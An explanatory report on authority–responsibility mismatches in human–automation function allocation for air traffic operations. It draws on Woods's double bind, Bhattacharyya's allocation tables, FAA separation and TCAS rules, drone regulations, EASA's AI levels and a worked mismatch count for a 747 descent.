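# Authority–responsibility mismatches in human–automation function allocation and air-ground operations

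## Authority, responsibility and the division of work between aircraft, controllers and automation

Function allocation is the design decision about which agent does each part of a shared task and which agent is responsible for the result. Agents are people or machines that can carry out actions, and in air transport they are mainly flight crews, air traffic controllers and the computers that assist them. Often the same agent does the work and is responsible for it. When the two are different agents, the allocation contains an authority–responsibility mismatch. The responsible agent then has to monitor work it is not doing, learn enough to judge it, and be ready to step in.

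During an ordinary descent towards Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a controller on the ground sets an airliner's place in the queue for the runway. The flight management system, an onboard computer, stores the route, calculates the speeds and altitudes for the descent, and flies it through the autopilot. The captain is responsible for the flight, including the part the computer is flying.

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, modelled arrivals at Schiphol with three aircraft on two routes that later merge. The first aircraft on each route begins with an optimal profile descent, a continuous descent with the engines close to idle and no level segments. The third aircraft follows 60 seconds behind one of them and uses interval management, adjusting its speed to keep a set spacing from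 the aircraft ahead. The controller can calculate the required speed and radio it to the crew, or the crew can calculate it on board from data that the other aircraft broadcasts.

The descent requires much the same work in both cases. Someone or something has to start it, slow the aircraft and extend the flaps. In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) call this taskwork, which is work the mission needs no matter who does it. They use teamwork for the work that arises only because agents share the job, such as radioing a speed, reading it back, or checking what the computer has done. Changing the allocation changes the teamwork. For example, a crew that calculates its own spacing speed no longer needs a speed from the controller, but it does need to know which aircraft to follow and how closely.

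For decades, the available equipment largely determined how work was divided between controllers and pilots. Bhattacharyya (2016) points out in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* that ground radar and voice radio shaped what controllers could tell pilots to do, and when. The modernisation programmes NextGen in the United States and SESAR in Europe loosen those constraints, so designers can now consider moving the task of spacing aircraft, or even of keeping them safely apart, to the cockpit. By 2016, the cargo airline UPS was using a limited form of cockpit-based merging and spacing on its revenue flights.

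### Capability, authority and responsibility

Bhattacharyya's thesis starts from the concept of operations, which describes what actions an operation needs, when they happen and who carries them out. An action is a piece of work that one agent carries out at one point in time. Some actions, such as starting the descent, happen once per flight, while others, such as calculating a spacing speed, may recur every second. For each action, a concept of operations should make three things unambiguous.

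Capability is an agent's ability to perform an action. It comes in degrees and varies between agents and with circumstances. For example, an agent that lacks information may be unable to do something it otherwise does well. An agent has authority for an action if the allocation assigns that agent to carry it out, regardless of its rank or right to give orders. Responsibility is accountability for the action's outcome, usually under law or policy.

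Bhattacharyya illustrates the three terms with two agents and three actions:

| Action | Capable of it | Has authority | Has responsibility | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | No |
| 2 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | No |

An arrival fits the abstract example well, with a flight crew as agent 1 and a controller as agent 2. Action 1 is extending the flaps, which only the crew can do. Action 3 is setting the landing order, which is the controller's job. Action 2 is calculating the spacing speed, which either could do. If the crew calculates the speed while the controller remains accountable for the spacing, the controller has to check the crew's result. This check is a monitoring action, which a list of who has authority for what does not include. Designers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose so that a second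 agent checks the result, but the checking still adds work.

In this example, agent 2 could also perform action 2 itself. If the designer instead made agent 2 responsible for action 1, which it cannot perform, agent 2 could at best detect through monitoring that things were going wrong. Both arrangements count as one mismatch each, although they leave agent 2 in quite different positions.

Allocations can also change in flight. Bhattacharyya gives two present-day examples: an alert from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which instructs a crew to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and a crew's acceptance of a clearance for a visual approach. Both change the pilots' tasks and responsibilities, so a table like the one above holds only for a stated phase of the operation.

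### Woods's double bind

Concern about people who answer for a machine's work predates these definitions. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods examined a hypothetical "computer consultant" of the kind expert-system builders then had in mind. Its designers concentrate on making a machine that usually produces correct solutions, and leave a person to collect the data and act on the answer. In a typical session, the user starts the machine, which controls what data the user gathers and then offers a solution. The user may ask for a justification before accepting or overriding the solution.

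The user remains responsible for the outcome, but Woods doubted that the user's authority to overrule the machine, which exists in principle, also exists in practice. The user has had little part in reaching the solution and in practice can only accept or reject it. Woods saw a danger that some users would come to reject everything, finding or creating reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others would give up the decision and never override the machine, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override could be so serious. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind. By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together, and the specialist takes charge of the problem.

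Woods did not test this experimentally, though the article cites earlier reports of the same dilemma with decision aids that did not use AI and with industrial control automation. The argument also depends on how the user filters solutions, which Woods suggests in a footnote describing with two quantities. Sensitivity is the user's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the user wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of being wrong.

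Suppose sensitivity is zero, so that good and bad solutions look alike to the user. Let p be the probability that the machine is right, A the loss from accepting a wrong solution, and R the loss from rejecting a right one. The average loss is (1 − p) × A if the user always accepts and p × R if the user always rejects. The user gains nothing by mixing the two policies, and does best to accept everything whenever A/R is smaller than p/(1 − p). If the machine is right 95% of the time, accepting everything is the better policy unless the loss from a wrong acceptance is more than 19 times the loss from a wrong rejection. We would therefore expect a sensible person who cannot judge the machine's output to adopt one of the two extremes that Woods described.

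A user who has some ability to tell good solutions from bad ones can do better by rejecting selectively. The bind gets worse as the user becomes less able to judge, a loss Woods thought quite possible. Recognising a bad solution takes expertise, and people who stop solving the problems themselves may not keep it. Users could work out their own answer and compare it with the machine's, but then they do the job a second time and still have to choose between accepting and rejecting the machine's answer.

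Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, later widened the term "double bind" to cover any situation in which practitioners are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary, whether or not a machine is involved. One of their two cases, taken from a study by Larry Hirschhorn, concerns written procedures at a nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and the plant's management required staff to follow them word for word. The procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted one another, and unforeseen situations arose. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, and also if they followed it and the job then failed. Waiting for formal permission to deviate held up production. As licensed professionals, they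 could also face personal fines. They coped through a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

The other case returns to the expert system. The machine runs the diagnosis as a series of questions, and the operator supplies the data. Calling the result "advice" does not release the operator, who can be wrong in hindsight in three ways:

- by ignoring advice that proves correct;
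- by following advice that proves inadequate;
- by rightly distrusting the advice and then failing to solve the problem alone.

Woods and colleagues describe the research on splitting authority from responsibility as limited but consistent. In the studies they cite, the split left operations less able to handle surprises outside the planned routines.

### Two meanings of authority

So far, "authority" has had two meanings. In Bhattacharyya's thesis, it belongs to the agent assigned to carry out an action. In Woods's article, it is a person's ability to overrule the machine. Woods and colleagues call this "effective authority", a phrase from Charles Billings, who argued that people cannot remain responsible for safe operation without it. A less confusing name for this second meaning is the power to intervene, which is the practical ability, including the necessary information and time, to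 change or stop what another agent does.

The two senses of mismatch have been conflated in the literature. Ijtsma and colleagues define authority as the requirement for an agent to execute a task, and they credit Woods with first identifying authority–responsibility mismatches. Woods did identify the general problem, but his 1985 article is about people who cannot effectively override the machine. A mismatch in the later sense requires only that one agent performs a task and another is responsible for the outcome. Treating the two as equivalent would imply that every use of an autopilot creates a double bind.

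The Schiphol arrival is a mismatch without a double bind, at least on a quiet day. The flight management system flies the descent, but the captain is responsible for it. The crew can see altitude, speed and planned path on their displays, and they know roughly what the aircraft should do next. They can do more than accept or reject the computer's plan, because they can also change its targets or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

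Controllers have used a similar power in trials of new air traffic concepts. Bhattacharyya reviews simulations with human participants in which controllers delegated conflict resolution to crews, a conflict being a predicted loss of safe spacing between aircraft. Controllers tended to cancel the delegation when they thought the pilots were leaving the resolution too late. Air and ground shared responsibility for separation in those trials, so they are not a clear example of a mismatch, but the controllers had a workable way to take the task back.

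When the expert system runs the diagnosis, the operator is still responsible for the result, which is the same mismatch as in the descent. The operator is also in a double bind, unable to examine the system's reasoning and able only to accept or reject its diagnosis.

An allocation can also move from the first condition towards the second without anyone changing it. Bhattacharyya describes how, when a controller suddenly changes an aircraft's route, the crew may have to reprogram the automation, answer the controller and find the charts for the new route, all at once. Authority and responsibility stay the same, but the captain has less time and attention to catch an error in the new descent.

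At the nuclear plant, by contrast, technicians both carried out the work and answered for it, so there was no mismatch in Bhattacharyya's terms. They were still in a double bind because they were not free to depart from the written steps. Analysts who search for mismatches will miss people in this position and will also find many mismatches that cause no trouble. They can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but they still have to ask what the responsible person could actually do.

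### Methods that settle who acts

The best-known methods for dividing work between people and machines assign actions without addressing accountability. The oldest, the Fitts list, comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts and nine other psychologists considered four possible futures for the human operator, from a fully automatic system with no operators to one in which people do most of the critical work with better displays and computers. To help choose among these, they compared what people and machines do well. Six of the list's eleven statements favour people, citing abilities such as improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. The other five favour the machines of the day, citing abilities such as responding quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once.

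Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each function to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, note that the list was originally presented more cautiously, with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to the comparison itself. They argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses, and that giving work to a computer creates new, often unexpected human weaknesses where designers had hoped to remove old ones. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list works as a rough theory of what gets automated, in which a function should go to a machine if the machine surpasses a person, and automation otherwise makes little sense. Even if that defence succeeds, it concerns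 performance, and knowing that a computer flies a smoother descent than a pilot does not settle who is responsible when the descent goes wrong.

Inconsistent terminology has made the gap between authority and responsibility harder to see. The 1951 report discusses what men and machines should each do under the heading "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines". According to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), US nuclear guidance still defines function allocation as "assigning responsibility for accomplishing functions" to personnel, automation or both. In these passages, "responsibility" means doing the work, which Bhattacharyya calls authority.

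A second approach, leftover allocation, automates as many functions as the technology permits and gives people the rest. The remaining tasks usually include monitoring the automation, which people do poorly, and nobody has chosen these tasks because they suit a person or belong together. This approach has encouraged a third, which ranks designs by level of automation. At one middle level, the machine acts only after a person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person intervenes within a limited time. Such scales describe a formal right to intervene, so they come closer to Woods's concern than the Fitts list does, but they do not record whether the person has enough information to use that right. Feigh and Pritchett observe that a system with a nominally low level of automation may in effect command a person who is too busy or too poorly informed to judge its suggestion. The level also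 does not identify who is accountable. A flight management system that proposes a speed and waits for the crew's approval sits at the same level whether the captain or the controller is accountable for the resulting spacing.

These approaches remain central to the field. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 sources for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose main technical basis for function allocation dates from 1983. About 39% of the sources described qualitative methods, 24% quantitative methods and 27% a mixture, and the quantitative methods were not significantly newer. Of the 123 sources, 112 mentioned levels of automation. Few cited the Fitts list by name, but its influence was clear in those that discussed keeping people involved, nearly all of which recommended leaving decisions to the human and giving routine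 work to the machine. The literature mostly favoured moderate levels of automation, and allocations that change with the situation over fixed ones.

The reviewers conclude that traditional methods have not kept up with plants in which operators, intelligent software and passive safety features all contribute to the same function. Their five research questions cover types of method, levels of automation, the Fitts list and simulation, but not how a method deals with accountability for outcomes. The review also describes one framework whose "authority" dimension is simply the level of automation, yet another use of the word. The reviewers selected studies with nuclear process control in mind and left out research on driving, so the percentages do not describe the whole field, but they give little reason to think the older gap has closed.

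Feigh and Pritchett took a different course. They proposed no new way of choosing an allocation, and set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

1. Each agent must be capable of every function it receives.
2. Each agent must be capable of its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The agents must be able to make the allocation work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
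4. The allocation must support the dynamics of the work, including its timing and the way one action affects another.
5. The allocation should result from deliberate design decisions.

Bhattacharyya connects these requirements to things an analyst can examine. Taskload, which bears on the second requirement, is the number of actions an agent has to perform, each counted as one. It differs from workload, which also depends on how capable the agent is. Information transfer occurs each time one agent needs a value that another has set, and it measures the coordination in the third requirement. Coherence, which bears on the fourth, is the degree to which each agent's actions belong together and use the same information. A pilot who flies with the control column while an autothrottle sets the thrust has a less coherent share of the work than it may seem, because the aircraft's pitch changes when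 the autothrottle changes the speed, and the pilot has to correct for it.

Responsibility bears mainly on the first three requirements. Feigh and Pritchett note that when designers divide work among people, they consider who can be responsible for a function as well as who can perform it, but they tend to judge a machine only on its performance in expected conditions. The person who remains responsible therefore takes on monitoring actions, which add to that person's taskload and require more information transfer. As a result, an allocation that looks balanced when the analyst charts only who performs each action may fail the second or third requirement when the chart also shows who is responsible for each action.

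## Finding out who is responsible under the rules

To fill in the responsibility column of an allocation table, an analyst has to consult the rules, which in aviation are spread across several documents with different legal force. In the United States, federal regulations set out the duties of pilots, and Order JO 7110.65, the air traffic control handbook of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the duties of controllers. The FAA also publishes the Aeronautical Information Manual, which explains both to pilots. Its *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* lists the duties of pilot and controller side by side for each procedure, so it is a convenient place to start. However, it is only an overview, and the FAA does not intend it to interpret the rules or to extend or reduce anyone's responsibilities. Entries in the table should therefore rest on the regulation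 or the order wherever possible.

For each action, the analyst writes down each outcome that someone has to answer for. When a controller assigns a speed to an arriving aircraft, for example, the controller answers for the distance to the aircraft ahead, and the pilot answers for whether the aircraft can safely fly at that speed, so the action needs two entries. Each entry also needs the conditions under which it applies, such as the airspace, the weather, and the event that starts or ends the duty.

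A document's verbs and date also matter. In the FAA's guidance circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), "must" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" a recommendation. The FAA changed several of its separation rules during 2026, and copies of the older wording are still online.

### The pilot in command and the controller

The basic rule for pilots is one sentence in *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. This authority is a legal right to decide, which differs from the power to intervene because pilots have it whether or not they have the time and information to use it.

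Because the rule covers the whole operation, the pilot in command is the default entry for anything the aircraft's own equipment does. The FAA's manual specifies some of the checks this responsibility involves. If a controller changes the runway or the arrival procedure, the pilots must verify that the flight management system has the correct changes loaded. When the automation is flying the whole procedure, they should monitor whether the aircraft turns at the right time and descends only once it is on course. An analyst can take monitoring actions like these directly from the manual.

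Pilots must also follow clearances. A clearance authorises a flight to proceed under stated conditions, so that aircraft known to the controller do not collide. According to the FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, another part of the manual, pilots must not deviate from a clearance without getting an amended one, except in an emergency or during a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. They can refuse a clearance, and they are responsible for requesting a different one if it would break a rule or, in their opinion, endanger the aircraft. They should keep within 10 knots of an assigned speed but may reject one that is below the minimum safe airspeed.

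Pilots have a clear legal right to refuse an instruction, but they may have to decide whether to do so without knowing the reasons for it, and they often know less about the surrounding traffic than the controller does. The FAA warns pilots that controllers cannot take time from their immediate duties to explain how they are handling a flight. A pilot who wants an explanation can write to or call the facility's chief controller.

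A controller's first priority is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts. Controllers separate flights operating under instrument flight rules (IFR), as airliners normally do. With radar, the minimum distance between two such aircraft at the same altitude is generally 3 miles within 40 miles of the antenna and 5 miles beyond that. An exception applies to IFR pilots who ask to choose their own altitude in clear weather ("VFR-on-top"). Outside certain busy airspace, these pilots are solely responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

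Pilots flying under visual flight rules (VFR) avoid traffic mainly by looking out of the window. Until recently, controllers had no defined standard for separating VFR aircraft from those flying under instrument flight rules (IFR), except in certain airspace around busier airports. The FAA's *Separation* (2026), a notice in force since 28 October, added a standard to the rules on basic radar service. Controllers can use visual separation, 500 feet of vertical distance, or "target resolution", which means keeping the two aircraft's radar targets from touching. They do not have to separate VFR helicopters from other helicopters.

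This change has left the handbook inconsistent for about eight weeks. Until 24 December, it still contains a statement that no separation minima apply to VFR aircraft outside the busier airspace. Walsh reports in *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* (2026) that a further notice removes the statement on that date. An analyst who found only the old statement would wrongly leave the controller out of the table.

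The FAA also makes the duties of pilots and controllers overlap on purpose, so that one can often compensate if the other fails. When the weather permits, a pilot on an IFR flight plan must still see and avoid other aircraft, even while a controller is separating the flight from traffic. Where duties overlap like this, the analyst should list both people and what each is responsible for, because listing only one would hide the redundancy.

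### When a pilot accepts visual separation

Controllers can replace the usual radar distances with visual separation, in which a tower controller or a pilot keeps two aircraft apart by sight. A tower controller who does this remains responsible, but much of the responsibility moves to the pilot when a pilot does it.

The FAA's *Section 2. Visual Separation*, an earlier version of the handbook's text, sets out the exchange that triggers the change. The controller describes the other aircraft's position, direction, type and, unless obvious, its intentions. The pilot confirms that the aircraft is in sight, and the controller instructs the pilot to maintain visual separation from it. A pilot can also volunteer, but must both report the traffic in sight and offer to maintain visual separation. The controller can then simply approve.

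Before this exchange, the controller is responsible for separation. Afterwards, the pilot is responsible for manoeuvring clear of the other aircraft or staying behind it, and for avoiding its wake turbulence. To reply "traffic in sight", the pilot must be able to see the other aircraft through the window, not just as a symbol on a cockpit traffic display.

The pilot's responsibility lasts until the flight paths diverge in altitude or course. A pilot who loses sight of the other aircraft, or can no longer accept the responsibility, must tell the controller promptly. The handbook requires approved separation both before and after visual separation. However, neither its paragraph on visual separation nor the pilots' manual specifies when the controller becomes responsible again after a pilot loses sight of the other aircraft. In the few seconds before the pilot reports this, the controller does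 not know that the pilot can no longer maintain visual separation.

The FAA's notice *Visual Separation* (2026), in force since 28 October 2026, requires controllers to intervene when they become aware that two radar targets will merge with less than 500 feet of vertical separation. They must issue instructions that establish approved separation, for example by assigning a heading or limiting an aircraft's altitude. Previously, a controller who saw that the targets were likely to merge only had to advise the pilots. The pilot is still responsible for maintaining visual separation, but the controller must now watch for the same danger.

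The new wording is somewhat unclear about how much the controller is responsible for. One sentence forbids controllers to let the targets merge with less than 500 feet between them, which makes the controller accountable for the result. The instruction to step in applies only once the controller "becomes aware" of the problem. A busy controller who never noticed two converging targets would have violated the prohibition but perhaps not the instruction. An analyst should copy both passages into the table's notes, because how closely the controller has to watch depends on which one is applied.

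In some situations, the controller can no longer pass responsibility for separation to the pilot. The FAA's *Interim Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026), effective from 18 March, ended visual separation for helicopters and powered-lift aircraft crossing the paths of arriving or departing traffic. The FAA's *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) makes the ban permanent from 24 December in Class B and Class C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, and in terminal radar service areas. The FAA had classed these crossings as a medium-risk hazard with a trend towards high risk, and judged the interim ban effective. The controller has to use another form of separation even if the helicopter pilot reports the other aircraft in sight.

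### Visual approaches

A visual approach clearance allows an IFR flight to proceed to the airport by sight, clear of clouds. Either the controller or the pilot can propose it. Who is responsible for separation depends on what the pilot has reported seeing, not on the clearance alone.

At an airport with a working control tower, a pilot who reports the preceding aircraft in sight and accepts an instruction to follow it is responsible for establishing a safe landing interval behind it and avoiding its wake. If the pilot can see the runway but not the preceding aircraft, the controller may still clear the approach. The FAA's *Chapter 7. Visual*, part of the controllers' handbook, then requires the controller to maintain radar separation until visual separation begins. The two cases need separate entries in the table, even though both are visual approaches.

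A pilot who can no longer follow the preceding aircraft must tell the controller immediately. If the aircraft cannot land and has to go around, the controller must keep it separated from other IFR traffic until it lands or the pilot cancels the IFR flight plan. The controller can again use visual separation to do this. The pilot remains responsible for avoiding terrain and obstacles, at least until the aircraft reaches any altitude the controller has assigned, even if responsibility for traffic has returned to the controller.

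### When a collision-avoidance system orders a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of ground controllers. The version on airliners, TCAS II, issues two kinds of message. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft, which they should look for without leaving their clearance. A resolution advisory gives them a vertical manoeuvre to fly, such as a climb or descent, or a limit on their current one. If both aircraft have the system working in its full mode, the two systems coordinate to keep their advisories compatible.

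A resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instructions, but stall, windshear and terrain warnings take precedence over it. In the report's terms, the equipment has authority for choosing the manoeuvre, and the crew, or sometimes the autopilot, has authority for flying it. According to the FAA, the equipment does not reduce the crew's responsibility for a safe flight. The pilot in command is therefore responsible for the operation of the aircraft before, during and after the manoeuvre.

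The controller's responsibility does change. Before the advisory, the controller answers for standard separation between IFR flights. After the manoeuvre, according to the FAA, the controller's facility is not responsible for providing the aircraft with standard separation from other aircraft, terrain or obstacles until one of these things happens:

- the aircraft returns to its assigned altitude and course;
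- the controller issues alternative instructions;
- a crew member tells the controller that the manoeuvre is complete.

Any one of these is enough to return the duty to the controller, so a radio call can do it even if the aircraft has not yet reached its previous altitude.

This rule relieves the controller of a duty without explicitly giving it to someone else. The general rule on the pilot in command still applies, but a crew following an advisory cannot provide standard IFR separation from every other aircraft in the area. Under the FAA's circular, a crew that disregards an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". But for a crew that obeys, the table should list the pilot in command as responsible for the aircraft and leave the entry for standard separation blank.

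Controllers learn of a resolution advisory only if the crew tells them, which crews should do as soon as practicable. Until then, a controller may unknowingly issue an instruction that contradicts the advisory. The FAA tells crews to keep following the advisory, because the risk of collision rises if one aircraft follows its advisory and the other manoeuvres the opposite way.

The crew's position during an advisory closely resembles Woods's double bind. They should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system strengthens or reverses the advisory. The FAA acknowledges that they may not have time to find out whether an advisory is false. They may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and can ensure separation themselves. Otherwise, they should comply at once.

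This comes close to Woods's extreme of accepting everything, although the crew keeps more control than the users Woods had in mind. If the autopilot is flying the manoeuvre and does not reach the required vertical speed, the pilot should disconnect it and fly by hand. The crew can check whether the advice is being followed much more easily than whether it is correct.

### Drones and the operating company

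Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations governs small commercial drones in the United States. Section 107.19 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the operation and gives that pilot final authority over it, much as § 91.3 does for the pilot of a crewed aircraft. Section 107.19 also explicitly requires that the remote pilot be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, so the person responsible must have some power to intervene.

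Part 107 is written for flights in which people can see the drone. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly one beyond visual line of sight. The proposed Part 108, which the FAA published on 7 August 2025, would create a standard route to such flights and raise the maximum weight from 55 to 1,320 pounds. AirData, a drone software company, describes Part 107 as a rule for individual remote pilots and Part 108 as one for organisations and operators.

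Under the proposal, the company would take on much of the responsibility that Part 107 places on the remote pilot. An operations supervisor would have overall charge of the company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee them as they took place. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. An allocation table would list the company, instead of the remote pilot, as responsible for many outcomes. A company can be responsible for training, maintenance and the choice of equipment, but a particular person still has to notice when a flight is going wrong. The analyst should therefore record which coordinator is watching each flight and what that coordinator can do to change it.

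The final wording of Part 108 was not yet public in early December 2026. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July, and *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that its substance remained undisclosed. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it. Any entry an analyst bases on the 2025 proposal is therefore provisional.

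The proposal would also require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. There are exceptions around airports and heliports, in Class B and C airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. A pilot without the broadcasting equipment could then be responsible for avoiding a drone that is hard to see from the cockpit. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

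### One person supervising several aircraft

Section 107.35 of Part 107 bars a person from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time, although the FAA can waive the restriction. In its Part 108 proposal, the FAA anticipates that a flight coordinator may oversee several highly automated aircraft at once.

Adding aircraft reduces the time available for each flight but leaves the responsibility column unchanged, since the same person or company appears in every row. If a coordinator needs 20 seconds to check one drone and has to check each drone every two minutes, six drones would take up all of the coordinator's time and leave none for dealing with a problem. A waiver or company procedure permitting a given number of aircraft shows that the arrangement is lawful, but the analyst still has to find out whether the coordinator can step in when two flights need help at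 the same time.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems partly by how much authority they leave to the user. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning applications, from 2024, has six levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user make a decision | Full |
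| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which covers levels 1 and 2.

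An AI tool that suggested a spacing speed to a pilot would be at EASA's level 1B. If it also adjusted the aircraft's speed while the pilot supervised, it would be at level 2B. EASA's levels give a first indication of the user's power to intervene but, like the older levels of automation, do not identify who is responsible. At level 3A, the user acts only after an alert and so depends on the system to detect that something is wrong.

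### Five actions in one arrival

Suppose the arrival described earlier takes place at a busy US airport, so the FAA's rules apply. The crew is using interval management, and onboard equipment calculates the spacing speed. Later the crew accepts visual separation from another airliner, receives a resolution advisory, and goes around from a visual approach.

The spacing speed is the hardest action to enter. The manual's rules on speed adjustments cover speeds that controllers assign or charts publish. Following a symbol on a display does not count as visual separation, so the controller is still responsible for the minimum distance between the aircraft. These general rules do not settle who is responsible for the larger spacing that the equipment is meant to maintain. An operator's specific approval or a local agreement might, and the analyst should check both before leaving the entry open.

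In the table, "gap" marks a point that the general rules leave unsettled.

| Action | Who carries it out | Who answers for the outcome | When this changes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the descent | Flight management system and autopilot | Pilot in command | No change | Yes |
| Calculate the spacing speed on board | Onboard equipment | Controller for minimum separation; gap for the chosen spacing | When the pilot accepts visual separation from the aircraft ahead; gap for the chosen spacing | Yes for minimum separation; undecided for the chosen spacing |
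| Stay clear of another airliner by sight | Flight crew | Pilot in command; controller must also prevent a merge with less than 500 feet of vertical separation | When the flight paths diverge; gap if the pilot loses sight and has not yet reported it | Partly, because of the controller's added duty |
| Choose the manoeuvre in a resolution advisory | TCAS | Pilot in command for the aircraft's safety; gap for standard separation after the manoeuvre | Controller's duty resumes on return to the clearance, new instructions or a report that the manoeuvre is complete | Yes |
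| Issue instructions separating the go-around from other IFR traffic | Controller | Controller | When the aircraft lands, the pilot cancels the IFR flight plan or a pilot accepts visual separation | No |

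## Listing the work and marking the mismatches

The arrival table covers only five actions. To check a whole concept of operations, an analyst has to list all the work, including routine parts that no rule mentions, and compare authority with responsibility row by row. The check needs only paper, so an analyst can do it before anyone has designed the displays or written the software. It has seven steps:

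1. Choose the phase of the operation and list the agents.
2. Break the work into actions.
3. Group the actions into functions according to their purpose.
4. Name the agent with authority for each function.
5. Name the agent with responsibility for it, and note the rule or assumption behind the entry.
6. Mark every function where the two agents differ, and count the marks.
7. Under each marked function, list the monitoring actions that the responsible agent will need.

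The second step is easy to get wrong because an analyst who starts from a list of manual flying tasks will miss the teamwork. For example, if the autopilot takes over control of the airspeed, the pilot has the new action of setting the target speed.

### A descent into Los Angeles

Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* works through such a list for a single aircraft. The study was a Georgia Tech project for NASA that ran from 2006 to 2010, and its contributors included Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh. They modelled a Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet to the final approach at Los Angeles. The model has two agents, a pilot and the flight deck automation. A script issues the controller's clearances at set times.

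The team described the work at four levels of abstraction, with 21 functions in all:

| Level | Functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mission goals | 2 | Fly and land safely |
| Priorities and values | 3 | Maintain flight rules and regulations |
| Generalised functions | 6 | Manage the lateral route; manage communication |
| Temporal functions | 10 | Control heading; control waypoints |

Each level is the purpose of the level below it and the means of achieving the level above it. For example, controlling the heading is a means of managing the aircraft's lateral route. The team looked for mismatches at the level of individual actions, which is below the ten temporal functions.

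It compared four allocations:

- **Highly automated.** Controllers send clearances by data link directly to the flight management system, which manages the route and the descent. The pilot sets the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes, runs the checklists and monitors the automation. Nobody had yet put this arrangement into service.
- **Mostly automated.** The pilot receives clearances by radio and programs them into the flight management system, which again manages the route and the descent.
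- **Mixed.** The flight management system manages the lateral route. The pilot manages the descent by setting altitude and speed targets on the mode control panel, a set of knobs and buttons that command the autopilot.
- **Mostly manual.** The pilot sets the heading targets on the panel as well.

Even in the mostly manual allocation, the autopilot and autothrottle move the controls. The pilot chooses the targets but does not fly by hand.

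### Counting the mismatches

Johnson found three mismatched functions in the highly automated allocation and one fewer at each step towards manual control. The last column of this table shows a recount of the mismatches in which the pilot is also responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed.

| Allocation | Mismatched functions | Johnson's count | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints, communication with controllers | 3 | 6 |
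| Mostly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed | Waypoints | 1 | 4 |
| Mostly manual | None | 0 | 3 |

The two counts differ only because of an assumption about certification. Johnson takes the autoflight system's certification to cover three basic tasks: holding a heading, an airspeed and a rate of climb or descent. On that basis, Johnson treats the system as having both authority and responsibility for these tasks, which the automation performs in all four allocations.

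The assumption does little harm if the purpose is only to compare the four allocations. The recount adds three to every row, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same.

It is much harder to defend as a statement about who is responsible for the flight. Certification is evidence that equipment meets a standard, but the US rule on the pilot in command has no exception for certified equipment. Johnson also argues elsewhere in the report that human operators are responsible for the final outcome of a mission and that automation has no sense of responsibility. The recount fits both the rule and that argument better.

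The difference matters most for the mostly manual allocation. In Johnson's own list of actions for that allocation, the pilot monitors heading trends and descent airspeed, both of which the automation controls. A designer who saw a count of zero might wrongly conclude that the pilot has no automation to supervise.

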